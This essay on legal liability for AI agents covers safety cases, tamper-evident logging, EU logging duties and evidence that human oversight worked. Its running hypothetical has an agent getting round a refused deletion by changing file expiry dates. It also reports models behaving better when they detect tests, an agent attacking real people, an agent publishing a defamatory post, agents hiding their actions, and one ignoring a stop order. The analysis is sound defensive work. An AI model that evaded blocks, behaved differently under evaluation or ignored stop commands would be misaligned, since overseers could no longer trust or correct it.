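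Some developers already publish something similar. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, into eight claims, several with sub-claims. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the reviewers saw only the company's own internal report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Although Anthropic made no redactions and METR expects different terms in future, Kelsey could not have done her job if the drug company had held such a veto.

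The logistics firm could not write a case like Anthropic's. Wasil and colleagues describe three kinds of technical evidence: how a model behaves, what happens inside it, and how its developer trained it. A firm that rents an agent can test its behaviour but usually cannot examine the model's internals or its training. But only the firm knows what permissions it gave the agent, whether its employees read what they approve, and where it keeps its copies.

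REACH divides the work between manufacturers and users in a way that would suit agents. A manufacturer's safety report covers the uses the manufacturer has identified, and a business that uses the substance outside the conditions described generally has to write its own report. Similarly, a developer could make the safety case for its agent on the condition that a person approves every deletion. A firm that kept the approval step could rely on that case and add evidence about its own employees and its copies of the agent. A firm that removed the step would have to argue for the safety of the whole arrangement. The developer would also have to warn its customers before changing the model, since the change could take them outside the scope of the case without their knowing.

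### Models that suspect a test

The trial runs in the firm's safety case are weaker evidence of safety if the agent can tell that they are trials. Recent models often consider this possibility. In one test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems easy to oversee are weakening.

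Models are also good at telling tests from real work when asked. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and tasks. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every kind of ordinary test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Exam-style questions and similar details of format revealed most of the tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models and found that the newest model from each of the three big American companies in the study was that company's best at the task.

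Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and findings on whether it does conflict. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same statement made little difference to how often the previous version cheated.

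OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models doing worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model only that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test was for substantially improved or worsened the results, depending on whether the description was correct.

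The value of a passed trial as evidence of safety depends on how often an unsafe agent would pass. Suppose the firm thinks its agent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a safe agent always passes. If an unsafe agent passes 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the agent is safe to 1 / (1 + 0.2), or 83%. Now suppose an unsafe agent recognises the trial 90% of the time and then behaves perfectly, and otherwise still passes 20% of the time. It passes 92% of the time overall, so a pass raises the probability that the agent is safe from 50% to only 52%.

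During a security test at the UK institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thought that nothing was real. If an agent deletes the wrong records in a trial, the failure should still count against it, even though it may have thought the records were not real.

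More realistic tests would help. Williams and colleagues took old conversations and had a new model write the next reply, which it seldom took for a test. When a type of misbehaviour became noticeably more or less common after a model's release, this method had predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But its estimate of how often one type would occur was 21 times too low, and a disaster that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not show up in a sample of one million. The method works best with private records of real use. Only developers have these for general chat, but the logistics firm has its own for storage work and could rerun last year's jobs on a copy of the account.

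The firm can also collect evidence that does not depend on the agent's behaviour. An engineer can log in with the agent's credentials and try to delete a dummy record. The storage system will refuse or allow the command regardless of whether the model can recognise a test. A deployer's safety case should rely on the agent's permissions and the separate copy, and claim as little as possible about the model.

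### An approved case after the harm

Suppose a regulator approved the firm's safety case in January, and the agent deleted the records in June. The US Supreme Court has not always given prior approval the same weight in cases about medical products. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst during a heart procedure, and the court held that the FDA's approval of the device barred the patient's claims about its design and warnings. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost an arm after an injection of an approved nausea drug. The court let her keep her compensation because the manufacturer remained responsible for its warning label and could have strengthened it. The results differed mainly because Congress wrote the statutes on devices and drugs differently.

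If approval were a full defence, the customer would bear the €400,000 even if the regulator had only checked that the file was complete, as under REACH. The firm would also have no financial reason to add a cheap new safeguard in March. But ignoring the safety case would waste a risk assessment dated before the accident, which a judge needs to guard against hindsight.

An approved case should therefore count as evidence of care, and carry more weight the more closely the regulator examined it. It should not create a general presumption of care, as some statutory safe harbours do. The firm would still have to prove that the agent was working within its approved scope, that the approval step and the separate copy were in place that night, and that nothing learned since January had undermined the argument. REACH already requires companies to update their files when they learn of new risks. If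 the developer replaced the model in March and the firm never repeated its trial runs, the agent that deleted the records was not the one the regulator approved.

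## Action logs as proof

A firm that must prove which precautions were in place on the night of the deletion needs a record from that night, because its employees were asleep and the agent took only seconds. The obvious record is the action log, which lists an agent's instructions, permissions, tool calls, approvals and results in chronological order. But a log contains only what someone set it up to record, and a court has little reason to trust a log that the firm could have rewritten before the trial.

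### What the log has to contain

The logistics firm's defence depends on four facts, and each needs its own kind of entry.

| Fact to prove | What the log needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Every tool call with its exact parameters, time and result, the account it used, and the model version | Nobody can tell the agent's deletion from an employee's |
| What it was allowed to do | The full instruction, the permissions in force, and who changed them and when | The firm can show today's settings but not that night's |
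| What the firm knew | Warnings from suppliers, failed tests and near misses, and when somebody read them | The firm cannot prove that a flaw was news to it |
| Which precautions were running | Each approval request and what the employee saw, each backup, and each test of it | The firm has only a policy describing what should have been running |

Yao proposes a similar duty of "forensic logging", covering prompts, tool calls, approvals, system state, permissions and any checks that the agent was still pursuing the user's goal. This includes most of the items in the table but omits what the deployer had learned from other sources, such as a supplier's warning.

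Log entries may also come from many places. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a hostile blog post about him after its contribution was rejected. Yao expects the evidence in that case to include configuration files, scheduled tasks, drafts, publication times and records of which model was running. Somebody would have to fit these together, which is much easier if the systems' clocks are synchronized.

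### Eight entries from the night of the deletion

Suppose the logistics firm's agent had permission to move files and change their expiry dates, but needed an employee's approval to delete anything. The agent's log follows.

| No. | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 June, 09:14 | The storage supplier warns that a flaw lets users delete files without approval, backups included, by changing the expiry date. The firm's administrator opens the message. |
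| 2 | 9 June, 16:30 | The administrator sets the agent's permissions: read, move, change expiry dates, delete with approval. |
| 3 | 12 June, 11:05 | An engineer uses the agent's credentials to try to delete a dummy record. The system refuses. |
| 4 | 14 June, 18:02 | An employee types: "Cut storage costs. Leave customer records alone." The agent starts work. |
| 5 | 15 June, 01:47:10 | The agent asks to delete 12,000 customer files. The system refuses, because nobody has approved it. |
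| 6 | 15 June, 01:47:16 | The agent sets the files' expiry date to today. The system accepts. |
| 7 | 15 June, 01:47:19 | The system deletes the files. |
| 8 | 15 June, 07:55 | An employee tries to restore them from the backup. The backup is empty. |

Without the first entry, the firm has a good defence. It told the agent to leave customer records alone, required approval for deletions and kept a backup. The third entry would help it most, because it shows that the firm tested the approval rule three days before the accident, using a method that did not depend on how the agent behaved. The agent got round the rule through a flaw that, as far as anyone can tell, the firm did not know about.

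The first entry counts heavily against the firm. Its administrator read about the flaw on 2 June and a week later gave the agent the permission that made it dangerous. The test on 12 June now looks worse too, because it tried the ordinary way of deleting a file, while the warning was about a different way. If the engineer had also tried to change the dummy record's expiry date and the system had blocked the change, the firm could have argued that it had dealt with the warning.

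Yao suggests four questions that a court can answer from a log. Did a person set an overall goal? Does a chain of steps connect that goal to the harmful act? Was the act within the agent's permissions? Did it cross a serious boundary, such as doing something irreversible, without confirmation? Here the goal was to save storage costs, and deleting files serves it. The agent had permission to change expiry dates but not to delete without approval, and it crossed the boundary six seconds after the system had refused. These answers describe the agent's conduct well, but they don't show that the firm had read the warning, which came by email and would not appear in a log of only the agent's actions.

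### Making alterations visible

The firm has an obvious reason to remove the first entry after the accident. Cryptography can make this detectable, in three steps.

**Hashing.** A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into a code beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Anyone can recompute the hash from the text, but there is no known practical way to find a different text with the same hash, so a hash can be used to identify a log entry.

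**Chaining.** Hashing each entry separately would reveal an altered entry but not a missing one. The logging software therefore includes the previous hash when it computes the next. If *e*ₙ is entry number *n*, *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of text, then

*h*₁ = *H*(*e*₁) and *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *e*ₙ).

Removing the warning changes every later hash, including the one attached to the failed restoration.

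A firm that controls its own log can remove the first entry and recompute the other seven hashes, and the new chain will be consistent. To prevent this, the software regularly sends the latest hash to an outsider. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta worked out the basic method in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). From 1995, a company using it published a weekly hash in the classified ads of the New York Times.

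Suppose the logistics firm emails its latest hash to the customer every evening at six. Nobody can work out the log's contents from the hash. But if the firm later produces a log without the warning, that log's hash for 2 June won't match the one in the customer's inbox.

The firm discovers the loss at 07:55 on 15 June but does not deposit the next hash until 18:00, which gives it ten hours to rewrite the overnight log. Depositing a hash every minute would leave almost no time for this, at little extra cost. The firm could also keep two versions of the log, deposit one hash with its insurer and another with its customer, and choose between them later. Naming a single recipient in advance prevents this.

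The agent also needs to be prevented from tampering with the logs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reportedly tried to hide their actions, and an agent that can delete customer files may be able to delete a log file in the same account. The logging software should run under credentials that the agent cannot use.

### What an intact log can still get wrong

A perfect chain proves that nobody has changed the entries since the deposit. It doesn't prove that they were complete or true.

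A hash chain does not reveal events that nobody logged. If the warning had gone to an employee's private phone, the log would start with the permission settings and every hash would still match. Agents can also use channels that their operators did not plan for. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, an investigation by METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over an unsanctioned message board. A log limited to approved tools would miss such exchanges.

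Entries can also be false from the start. The software might write "backup complete" whenever the backup program finishes, even if it copied nothing, or record a human approval when a script pressed the button. Hashing would preserve the false entry unchanged. Even when a person did press the button, a log of button presses can't show whether they checked what they were approving.

The best check on both problems is a record kept by someone outside the firm. The storage supplier has its own list of commands from the agent's account, and its mail server shows when it sent the warning. A court should give more weight to a log entry that matches an outside record, and should be wary if the firm's log is the only evidence for the fact its defence depends on.

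### Why running the agent again proves little

If the log is incomplete, the firm may offer to repeat the task to show that its agent behaves well. A hundred clean reruns would not rule out rare failures, because an agent that goes wrong in 0.3% of runs has about a 74% chance of completing all hundred correctly.

The rerun also differs from the original task. Models usually choose each word partly at random. Even with that randomness switched off, results can vary because the servers process many customers' requests together, and the grouping affects rounding errors. The developer may have updated or withdrawn the model. And the files are gone, so the storage system will return different results.

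Reruns are more useful if the log contains everything the agent saw and wrote, because engineers can then restart from the moment after the system refused the deletion. If the agent changes the expiry date in 30 of 100 such runs, this suggests that a modest amount of testing would have exposed the problem. The log is still needed to prove what happened on 15 June.

The log may also contain the agent's reasons. Just before changing the expiry date, it might have written, "These files are duplicates, so removing them is safe." Courts should treat such reasons with caution. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old by now, but a newer model's reasoning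 may not fully account for what produced its action either.

An explanation the agent gives the next morning is even weaker evidence. The model has no memory of the night apart from the log, so it reads the log and writes a plausible story, as an outsider might. Stated reasons are best used as leads. For example, if the agent wrote that the files were duplicates, investigators can check whether the storage system had labelled them as duplicates.

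### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act has three articles on logs, all limited to high-risk systems.

- **Article 12** requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* sets out, the log must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider follow the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor it.
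- **Article 19** requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*.
- **Article 26(6)** gives deployers the same duty for logs under their control, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. In both cases other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union adopted amendments that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

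The purposes listed in Article 12 do not include helping an injured person prove a claim, and its requirements reflect this. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Other providers must decide for themselves which events are relevant. The storage agent is probably not high-risk, in which case Article 12 does not require it to have a log. Even for a high-risk agent, the duty covers only logs that the system generates automatically, which do not include the supplier's warning.

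### Six months against six years

In England a customer usually has six years to sue for breach of contract or carelessness. In Germany the ordinary period is three years, counted from the end of the year in which the customer learned of the claim or should have. A log kept for six months can be deleted long before either period ends. If the customer did not need its records until an audit in January, a firm that kept logs for only the legal minimum could have deleted the 15 June entries in December.

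The evidence about precautions disappears first, because it is the oldest. Suppose the agent had worked for two years with the permissions it received at the start. The log would show its recent actions, but the entry recording who set those permissions, and what they had read beforehand, would have expired eighteen months ago. Entries about permissions, tests and warnings should therefore be kept for as long as the setting they concern is in use, plus the time allowed for a claim.

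The amended AI Act contains a similar mismatch. For the systems it supervises directly, the European Union's AI Office can order companies to retain data and has five years to impose a fine. But a deployer can lawfully delete a log in the seventh month, so an order issued in the second year could come too late to preserve it.

German traffic law deals with this more sensibly. Under section 63a of the Road Traffic Act, cars with automated driving functions store the time and place whenever control passes between the driver and the system. The storage period is six months, or three years if the car is in an accident. The car's keeper must also arrange for others to receive the data if they need it for a claim about the accident. A law on AI agents could copy this, with the longer period starting as soon as the deployer learns of a loss or receives a complaint. That would not help a customer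 who first notices a loss after seven months, which is a reason to keep entries about irreversible actions longer from the start.

### Recorders in cars

UN Regulation 157, an international technical rule for cars that can stay in lane without the driver steering, requires a purpose-built log. The car must record each time the lane-keeping system is switched on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision, along with a few other events. Each entry has a time and, for some events, a reason. The data must survive a serious crash and resist tampering.

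The list is short because regulators knew that the question after a crash would be who was driving. The recorder provides good evidence of that but much less evidence of why the car failed to brake, for which investigators need other data. Deployers of agents face a greater variety of questions, but a short list of required entries would still work for the most serious ones. A legislature could require fixed entries for a few kinds of action, such as deleting data, spending money or publishing something, and let deployers decide what to log for other actions.

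### Records for the user

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on 21 July 2026, which would require some consumer agents to keep records. The bill's June discussion draft covers agents that a user authorises to act on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. These agents would have to record their actions in real time for the user and hand over the records on request. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would identify or write standards for auditable records. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, could treat each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. The bill is still before the Senate Commerce Committee.

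These records would protect users from their own agents. If the law had covered Heyneman's agent, he could have demanded a full account of its negotiations in Davos, but the organisers could not have, because the bill gives outsiders no right to the records. The bill also excuses an agent from handing over anything the user had told it to delete. That makes sense as a privacy rule for shoppers, but it would be a poor rule for deployers, who could order the agent to delete the entries a claimant needs. As Davis Wright Tremaine points out, the bill also leaves open who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority.

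### When the log is missing

A duty to keep logs achieves little if a firm gains by breaking it. Under the ordinary fault rule, the firm with the eight entries would be better off with none, because the customer would then have no evidence of carelessness. Courts and reformers have proposed several ways to remove that advantage.

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), an independent report commissioned by the European Commission, recommends that if a log is absent, or the victim cannot get reasonable access to it, courts should apply a rebuttable presumption of whatever the missing information would have helped to prove. For instance, a missing record of permissions would lead to a presumption about fault, and a missing record of commands to one about causation. The report would require producers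 to build in logging, and an operator who had to pay because the product lacked it would have a claim against the producer.

If logs are missing or selective, Yao would let courts shift the burden of proof to the developer or deployer that controlled the logging. Courts could instead draw an adverse inference, concluding that the evidence the company should have produced would have hurt its case. Yao's reason is that the company most likely to be sued also decides what to record, which is a conflict of interest.

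American federal courts are much more cautious. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic information that a party should have preserved for a pending or reasonably foreseeable lawsuit. *Judicature*'s commentary *Rule 37(e)* (2015) explains that the rule creates no duty to preserve anything and applies only if the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the information, the information is lost, and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the missing log. The judge may allow an adverse inference or decide the case against the party only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of the information.

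| What happened to the log | Expert group | Yao | Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm never switched logging on | Presumption against the firm | Adverse inference or burden shift | No sanction |
| The firm deleted it on schedule, with no claim in prospect | Presumption against the firm | For the court to decide | No sanction |
| The firm carelessly lost it after the customer complained | Presumption against the firm | Adverse inference or burden shift | Measures to cure the damage, but no adverse inference |
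| The firm destroyed it to hide it from the customer | Presumption against the firm | Adverse inference or burden shift | Adverse inference, or judgment for the customer |

Before 2015, several US federal appeals courts allowed an adverse inference when a party lost evidence through mere carelessness. The committee that drafted the new American rule reasonably replied that a log lost by accident could have favoured either side. Suppose half of all deployers are careless, and that careful and careless ones alike lose 5% of their logs by accident. A missing log is then equally likely to have come from either kind. If the careless ones also deliberately destroy 40% of their remaining logs, they are missing 43% in total, and the probability that a deployer with a missing log was careless rises to 0.43 / (0.43 + 0.05), or about 90%. The strength of the inference therefore depends on how often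 people destroy evidence, and the rule requires proof that the party in question did so.

Intent is hard to prove. FBT Gibbons' *Unintentional Consequences* describes a federal case in Maryland in which the evidence did not establish it. The rule also does nothing about a firm that never kept a log, which may be the most common problem with AI agents. A separate legal duty to keep logs would help a little. If a party knew of such a duty and usually obeyed it, the *Judicature* commentary notes, a violation may look deliberate. Courts could also help by treating a log on the developer's servers as the deployer's responsibility. They already tend to hold a party responsible for data stored elsewhere when it has a contractual right to that data, and they have sanctioned a party that stopped paying a company to store its files.

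If the burden of proof is reversed and the firm has to prove its care, a missing log weakens the firm's case whether it was lost by accident, destroyed or never created, so the judge doesn't have to investigate the firm's motives. This would give careful firms a reason to keep logs, and careless firms would gain nothing by not keeping them.

The proposal leaves a gap because the customer still has to prove that the agent caused the harm. With no record of which account issued the command, the firm could say that a hacker or an employee might have deleted the files, and the customer would lose before the firm had to prove anything. The presumption from 2019 is most useful here. If the firm had an agent with access to the files and cannot produce the log, the court should presume that the agent deleted them, unless the firm proves otherwise. The presumption should apply only if the firm should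 still have had the log when the customer asked for it, to be fair to firms that delete their logs on schedule.

### Privacy

A complete log of an agent's work can contain customers' messages, employees' names and the contents of every file the agent opened. EU data-protection law requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as necessary. Keeping complete logs for six years in case somebody sues would be hard to justify, and would expose more data to hackers.

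Most of the eight entries need very little personal data, however. The court has to know that the agent changed the expiry dates of 12,000 customer files, but it usually doesn't need to know what was in them. The firm could keep file numbers, commands, times and permissions for years, and erase the contents after a few weeks unless somebody complains. Data-protection law makes this easier, because the right to erasure does not apply to data that an organisation needs to bring or defend a legal claim.

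A firm can erase an entry without breaking the hash chain if the software chains the hashes of entries instead of their text. The firm erases the text and keeps its hash, so the rest of the chain can still be verified. However, someone could recover a short entry, such as a phone number, by hashing every possible number until one matches the remaining hash. To prevent this, the software should add a secret random value to each entry before hashing it, and erase that value along with the text.

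### Cost

Storage is the cheapest part of logging. If each weekly run of the agent produces 20 megabytes of logs, a year of runs produces about one gigabyte. At two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping six years of logs would cost the firm about twelve cents a month. An agent that handles thousands of calls a day would produce far more data, but it would presumably also bring in more revenue.

The larger costs are setting up the log, testing it, and paying somebody to read it once a customer sues, and they are hardest on small deployers. For the firm with assets of only €80,000, narrower permissions paid off only if proof cost less than €1,000 a year, and a consultant could easily charge that much for a few days' work. This is a good argument for requiring developers to build in logging, since they can do it once for all their customers. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies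 would require logging only where it is proportionate, considering feasibility, cost, the size of the risk, other ways of getting the information, and the effect on other people's rights. By that test, an agent that can erase a customer's archive needs a good log, while one that can only read public web pages may need hardly any.

### Self-incrimination

A further possible objection, that the law would force the firm to write the evidence against itself, is weak in a claim for compensation. Courts routinely order companies to hand over damaging documents, and the Product Liability Directive already lets judges presume a defect when a manufacturer refuses to do so.

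The objection is more serious if prosecutors can use the same log. In the United States, companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, and the Supreme Court held in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) that an employee in charge of a company's records cannot withhold them on the ground that they would incriminate him personally. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights distinguished forced answers to questions from documents that exist independently of the suspect's will. A log that the law compels a firm to create does not fall clearly on either side of that distinction, but lorry drivers have had to record their hours for decades, and police use those records.

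Employees have a better case than the firm for objecting to disclosure. The administrator who opened the supplier's warning did not choose to keep a log, and could lose a job or face prosecution over one click. The firm's liability to the customer depends on what the firm knew, so the customer's copy of the log can usually identify the administrator by role. The firm can keep the name separately and disclose it if a court decides it matters.

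Engineers who know that a judge may read their warnings might raise them in conversation instead of writing them down. Under the ordinary rule, this could help the firm, because the customer, who has the burden of proof, would find no record of the warnings. With the burden reversed, a firm without records cannot prove that it considered the risk, so its lawyers would have good reason to tell engineers to put their warnings, and the firm's response, in writing.

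## Evidence that human oversight worked

Suppose the storage agent had asked to delete the 12,000 customer files on an ordinary working day, and an employee had clicked "approve". The log would record the request, the time and the employee's account. The logistics firm would say that a person had checked the deletion. That defence contains three separate claims:

- The firm had assigned a person to oversee the agent.
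- That person could have stopped the deletion.
- That person would normally have noticed that the deletion was wrong.

A staff rota can prove the assignment, and a test of the "reject" button can prove the power to stop a deletion. The approval record is weak evidence that the employee would notice an error. Even an unaltered log proves only that somebody using that account clicked. The employee may have read every file name or been on the phone. Since nobody caught this particular error, the firm can only try to show that its check normally works.

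### An agent nobody was reading

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a popular charting tool. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the maintainers want every contribution to have a person behind it who understands the code. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then researched him and published an angry post that called him insecure and prejudiced and presented invented details as fact.

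The agent's deployer later came forward anonymously. In the account Shambaugh quotes, the deployer denied ordering the attack and admitted not reading the post before it appeared. When the agent reported comments on its work, the deployer usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported the angry reaction to its post, the deployer told it to act more professionally and left it running for six days.

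The person in charge could send the agent messages or switch it off. But the agent worked for 59 hours without a break, and Shambaugh found that it had published the attack eight hours in. Being able to intervene was not a reliable safeguard unless the agent had to wait for approval before publishing. Even then, a deployer who didn't want questions might have approved the post without reading it.

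Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted alone, a 20% chance that the deployer directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it and pretended to be an AI. He cannot be more certain because outsiders have records only of what the agent did on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. Under the ordinary rule, he would have to prove what the deployer did or neglected, relying mostly on the deployer's anonymous account of events. Under the proposal, the deployer would lose the case based on that account, since someone who read nothing can hardly have taken every feasible step.

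### How often people approve what they should refuse

*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a statement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), describes automation bias as a tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well so far. An employee who has approved 400 harmless deletions has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, and so approves a harmful one when it comes.

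The largest recent test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent, and in each session replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. A firm's own staff might refuse more often, because the testers weren't risking their own projects and Anthropic was arguing for an automated replacement. Those two factors less easily explain the drop during a session.

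What reviewers see also matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each review 12 agent requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays. In one example, the user has told the agent to send an auditor summary totals only, but the agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks fine, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know what happened earlier.

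| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

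The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance. The gap between the top and bottom rows is large, but these volunteers saw far more unsafe requests than a real reviewer would and may have been more suspicious.

Yan (2026) found in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that setting rules in advance did not help people stop an agent from overreaching. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group could set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The agent carried out 148 excessive actions in that group, 133 of them just after the user had approved them. The group blocked about 20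 percentage points less overreach than people who approved or refused each action as it came.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. The 97% approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness, because if one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%.

Many users also stop approving individual actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in an Anthropic study of February 2026, new users let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reports that this share passes 40% by a user's 750th session, while interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to about 9%. Experienced users seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. A deployer should be able to rely on that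 kind of oversight, but an approval log will not prove that it took place.

### Planting known errors

A firm can directly measure how well its reviewers catch bad requests by adding some that it knows to be wrong to the normal queue and counting how many they reject. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. The firm needs to change only the text on the reviewer's screen, so that approving a planted request doesn't delete anything.

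Suppose the reviewers reject 150 of 200 planted requests. The detection rate *d* is 75%, and with *n* requests the 95% interval is roughly

*d* ± 1.96 × √(*d*(1 − *d*) / *n*) = 0.75 ± 0.06,

or 69% to 81%. If the firm had planted only 20 requests and the reviewers had caught 15, the interval would run from about 56% to 94%, and the reviewers might be little better than a coin toss.

The safety case for the storage agent relied on a small trial in which employees refused 18 of 20 planted requests. The true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%, calculated by a method suited to small samples. At 70%, the yearly risk of a permanent loss rises from 0.15% to 0.44%, only just within the 0.5% limit.

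The interval accounts for chance but not for flaws in the test. Planted errors have to resemble the mistakes the agent really makes, and reviewers mustn't be able to spot them by their format. The firm should spread them over the whole day, because a test run only when reviewers are rested would overstate how well they do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people monitor an agent varies with how much time they have, how tired they are, how much they trust it and how risky the task feels. The firm also has to count how many good requests its reviewers reject, since a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything.

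At a 75% detection rate, reviewers still miss one wrong deletion in four. Whether the firm took every feasible step depends on what would have raised the rate and how much that would have cost. Showing the reviewer the user's original instruction costs almost nothing, and a firm that left it out would have trouble explaining why. If a firm measured a detection rate of 13% and changed nothing, that measurement would be strong evidence for the customer.

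### What a person can judge in ten seconds

Suppose the firm now runs agents for many customers, and one employee receives 500 approval requests a day. At ten seconds each, reviewing them takes about 83 minutes, which looks like a manageable part of a job.

An employee reviewing an agent's request can see in ten seconds that a payment has one zero too many, that a recipient works for a competitor, or that a folder has a customer's name on it. Nobody can open 12,000 files in that time, or find out where the contents of report.csv came from. Even short requests can leave out a lot. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command to run setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In the paper's analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those the user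 had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't include enough information for the user to decide.

Volunteers needed 33 seconds per request with the best display. At that rate, 500 requests would take more than four and a half hours. If the €10,000 that the firm budgeted for human approval pays for ten-second checks, 33-second checks would cost about €33,000. The employee would also reach the fiftieth request early in the day, and by that point Anthropic's testers had almost stopped noticing anything.

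A better plan is to ask for approval less often. If only 20 of the 500 actions are irreversible, the employee can spend a full minute on each and finish in 20 minutes. The other 480 can go ahead without approval, provided the firm really can undo them. A court should therefore treat 20 slow approvals, made with the right information on the screen, as better evidence of care than 500 quick ones.

### Stop drills, alerts and near misses

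A firm should use a drill to show that a person could intervene. An engineer runs the agent on dummy records, gives it a bad instruction and times how long the staff take to stop it. If they take 40 seconds, the firm cannot claim that they would have prevented a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. The drill should also check the state of the records after the stop, since an agent halted while moving an archive may leave some files missing from both the old and new locations.

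The drill should also test stopping the agent by cutting off its credentials, which works whatever the agent does, because a typed "stop" works only if the agent obeys it. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop.

Alerts are useful if they trigger a response. On the night of 15 June, the storage system blocked the agent's request to delete the files, and the agent found a way round the block six seconds later. No employee could have reacted in time, but software could have suspended the agent as soon as the first request was blocked. Claude Code's automated mode goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, but a rule with that threshold would have acted too late to save the customer's records.

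Approving a long script in two seconds suggests that the reviewer didn't read it, but a two-hour response time isn't proof of careful review, because the reviewer may have been away. The share of alerts that staff acted on can also mislead, because most alerts may be false alarms, so the firm should record the reason for each dismissal.

Changes made after a near miss are perhaps the most persuasive evidence. If the agent had tried the trick with expiry dates in May and the firm had withdrawn the relevant permission the next day, a judge could see that someone was reading the alerts and had the authority to act on them. If the firm had instead closed the alert without comment, its oversight would have been mostly a formality.

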